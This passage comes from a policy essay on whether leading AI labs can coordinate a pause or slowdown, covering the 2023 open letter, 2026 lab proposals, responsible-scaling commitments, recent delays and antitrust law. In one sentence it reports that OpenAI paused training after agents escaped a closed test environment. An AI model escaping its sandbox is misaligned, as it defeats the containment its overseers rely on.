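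Companies can also look for ways around a test, as Genentech did when it built an artificial insulin gene that the guidelines did not cover. That route happened to be safer, but an AI company might divide a model into parts that each stay below the threshold, which would avoid the delay without protecting anyone.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter said the pause should be verifiable and include all the main developers, and that governments should impose one if the companies did not act quickly.

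Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because no company could be confident the others would follow. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

Amodei rejected the idea at the time for a different reason. He argues that researchers would have learned little from extra time with the models of 2023, because those models could not deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His objection to the timing is reasonable, but it also served his interests, since he was building the next model.

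The letter asked for much more than the Berg letter had. Most biologists gave up only a few experiments, while the leading AI companies would have had to stop their main work. The letter's failure is evidence that broad public appeals are unlikely to work, but it is weaker evidence against a narrow agreement among the companies.

### What the companies asked for in 2026

By 2026 the people running the laboratories were asking for limits themselves. They did not all ask for the same thing.

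| Date | Proposal | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development | Several well-resourced laboratories, in several countries, stop on the same terms and can verify that the others have stopped |
| 12 September | Amodei proposes outside evaluators inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, then talks with authoritarian states | None for the evaluators at Anthropic; some of the company agreements need government support |
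| 12 September | Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomes consistent federal safety requirements | No need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting |
| 30 November | Amodei wants a law that includes speed limits on AI improving itself | Anthropic starts with a shorter wait of its own |
| 30 November | Altman wants limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people | The limits rise as safety measures and human abilities improve |

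Anthropic's June conditions are the strictest, and they would be very hard to meet. A pause would need agreed ways to trigger and end it, and someone to settle disputes. Anthropic admitted that stopping alone would change which company led without creating the wider discussion it wanted. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal an extremely complex process of AI arms control and argues that the race can't slow down.

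In September Amodei proposed something more limited, which he calls pacing. Companies could continue training and technical progress, but they would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. These evaluators would have the same sort of access as employees and would watch the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He thinks that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used them well.

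Requiring these evaluators is a rule about safe practice that could make a limit on speed possible. The evaluators would raise q, the chance of detection in the inequality, but they would not impose the penalty.

Altman's position changed over the summer. In July he told reporters that slowing down as models became more capable was in everyone's interest, according to Axios. The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026) reported that in September he told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other laboratories. In an interview described in Oreskovic's *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (2026), he urged the industry to put egos and competition aside and suggested that a coordinated plan might be near. He accepted that the shift towards safety would have a downside, according to Bloomberg's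 *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

Altman's November proposal would cap AI systems' capability rather than the speed of their development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes him saying that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. But there is no accepted measure of how intelligent a system is relative to people, so it's hard to see how one company could tell that another had exceeded the cap.

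In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He wants legislation built on three principles about safe practice (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) and two about pace (speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole).

Companies might ask for a law that slows them down because, like the five companies in the opening example, each would be better off if all of them had to pause but worse off if it paused alone. A sceptic can answer that the leading companies would also benefit from rules that froze their lead. Companies would ask for binding rules in either case, so the requests alone can't show which explanation is right. How companies act while no rule binds them is better evidence.

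### Promises to pause

The oldest promise of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the charter does not define which projects would qualify or what coming close means. OpenAI could therefore avoid the commitment without openly breaking it.

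Later promises were more specific. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, ruled out further development of any model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards.

Both companies then made their promises more dependent on what others did. OpenAI's April 2025 revision kept a halt for the most dangerous capabilities, but allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the commitment to pause on its own. The new version described delaying development if Anthropic was leading the race and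 considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

This roughly matches the inequality. A company that promises unconditionally to stop gives G to whichever competitor carries on, and it loses more by keeping that promise as the race tightens. A conditional promise is easier to keep, but no company will stop if each waits for the others to stop first.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This condition depends on the company's own judgement, so an outsider could not easily tell when it had been met.

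### What has slowed down so far

OpenAI has interrupted its training at least twice. According to Axios, Altman said the breach of Hugging Face forced the first pause, in July. The second came in September, after agents again escaped from a closed test environment. Both pauses followed accidents at OpenAI and did not depend on what other companies did.

Anthropic's delay is more interesting because no particular accident prompted it. Landymore reports that the company postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. Hours later Altman also called for limits and pointed to OpenAI's pause in September.

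The 14-day wait is less impressive. Michael Parekh notes in a 2 December newsletter, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A company that believed safety required 60 days would be taking a risk by waiting only 14, but if it waited 60 days on its own, it would lose ground to competitors that did not. Anthropic's choice of 14 days may be a fair indication of how much restraint a leading company will accept without an agreement.

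Investors did not seem to mind the six-week delay. Parekh, citing Reuters, says Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. If investors had thought the delay would make the company fall behind its competitors, the price should have fallen. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have expected the government to make competitors wait too. Still, the rise suggests that the competitive advantage at stake in a short delay is much smaller than the one that makes a long pause so hard to enforce.

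The US government has also slowed the release of models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it after officials found that it had similar capabilities. These orders restricted customers' access to the models but did not stop either company from training new ones.

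None of these delays came from an agreement among competitors with a way to verify and punish breaches. Individual companies have slowed down for weeks at a time, which is more than anyone achieved in 2023. No one has yet tested whether they can slow down together for longer.

### Why competition law is harder on a pause

American antitrust law treats a shared safety standard much more leniently than an agreement to produce less. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A safety standard can pass, since it may improve products and leaves companies free to compete on everything else. But a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output. Courts ordinarily condemn such agreements, along with agreements to fix prices, without hearing any justification, because they have found that both nearly always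 hurt customers.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the country, and that the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise.

The legal risk depends on how a company comes to pause. Felstead goes through the versions that Alaga and Schuett proposed:

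- A company that stops independently faces little risk, because there is no agreement.
- Companies that sign a contract to stop together face a considerable risk.
- If each company makes a separate contract with the same auditor, whose findings trigger the pause, they have a better argument. However, one company's failed test still restricts another's output.
- Companies that stop because a law requires it do not break antitrust law.

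A written commitment, a duty to notify competitors and a penalty for cheating would help make a pause work, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. The plaintiff could claim three times the damages. The subscribers who sued in September pointed mainly to the executives' public statements, according to the Associated Press.

Amodei had wanted the government to make such talks possible, if necessary through a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. The companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration's reply appears in the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" suggests that officials suspected the companies of trying to keep out smaller competitors. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted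 the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition. But many wanted guidance from the agencies, which is needed partly because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies can already do more joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

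That room is probably enough for shared tests and incident reports. A binding pause would be much safer legally if Congress ordered it. Even the subscribers suing the companies do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).
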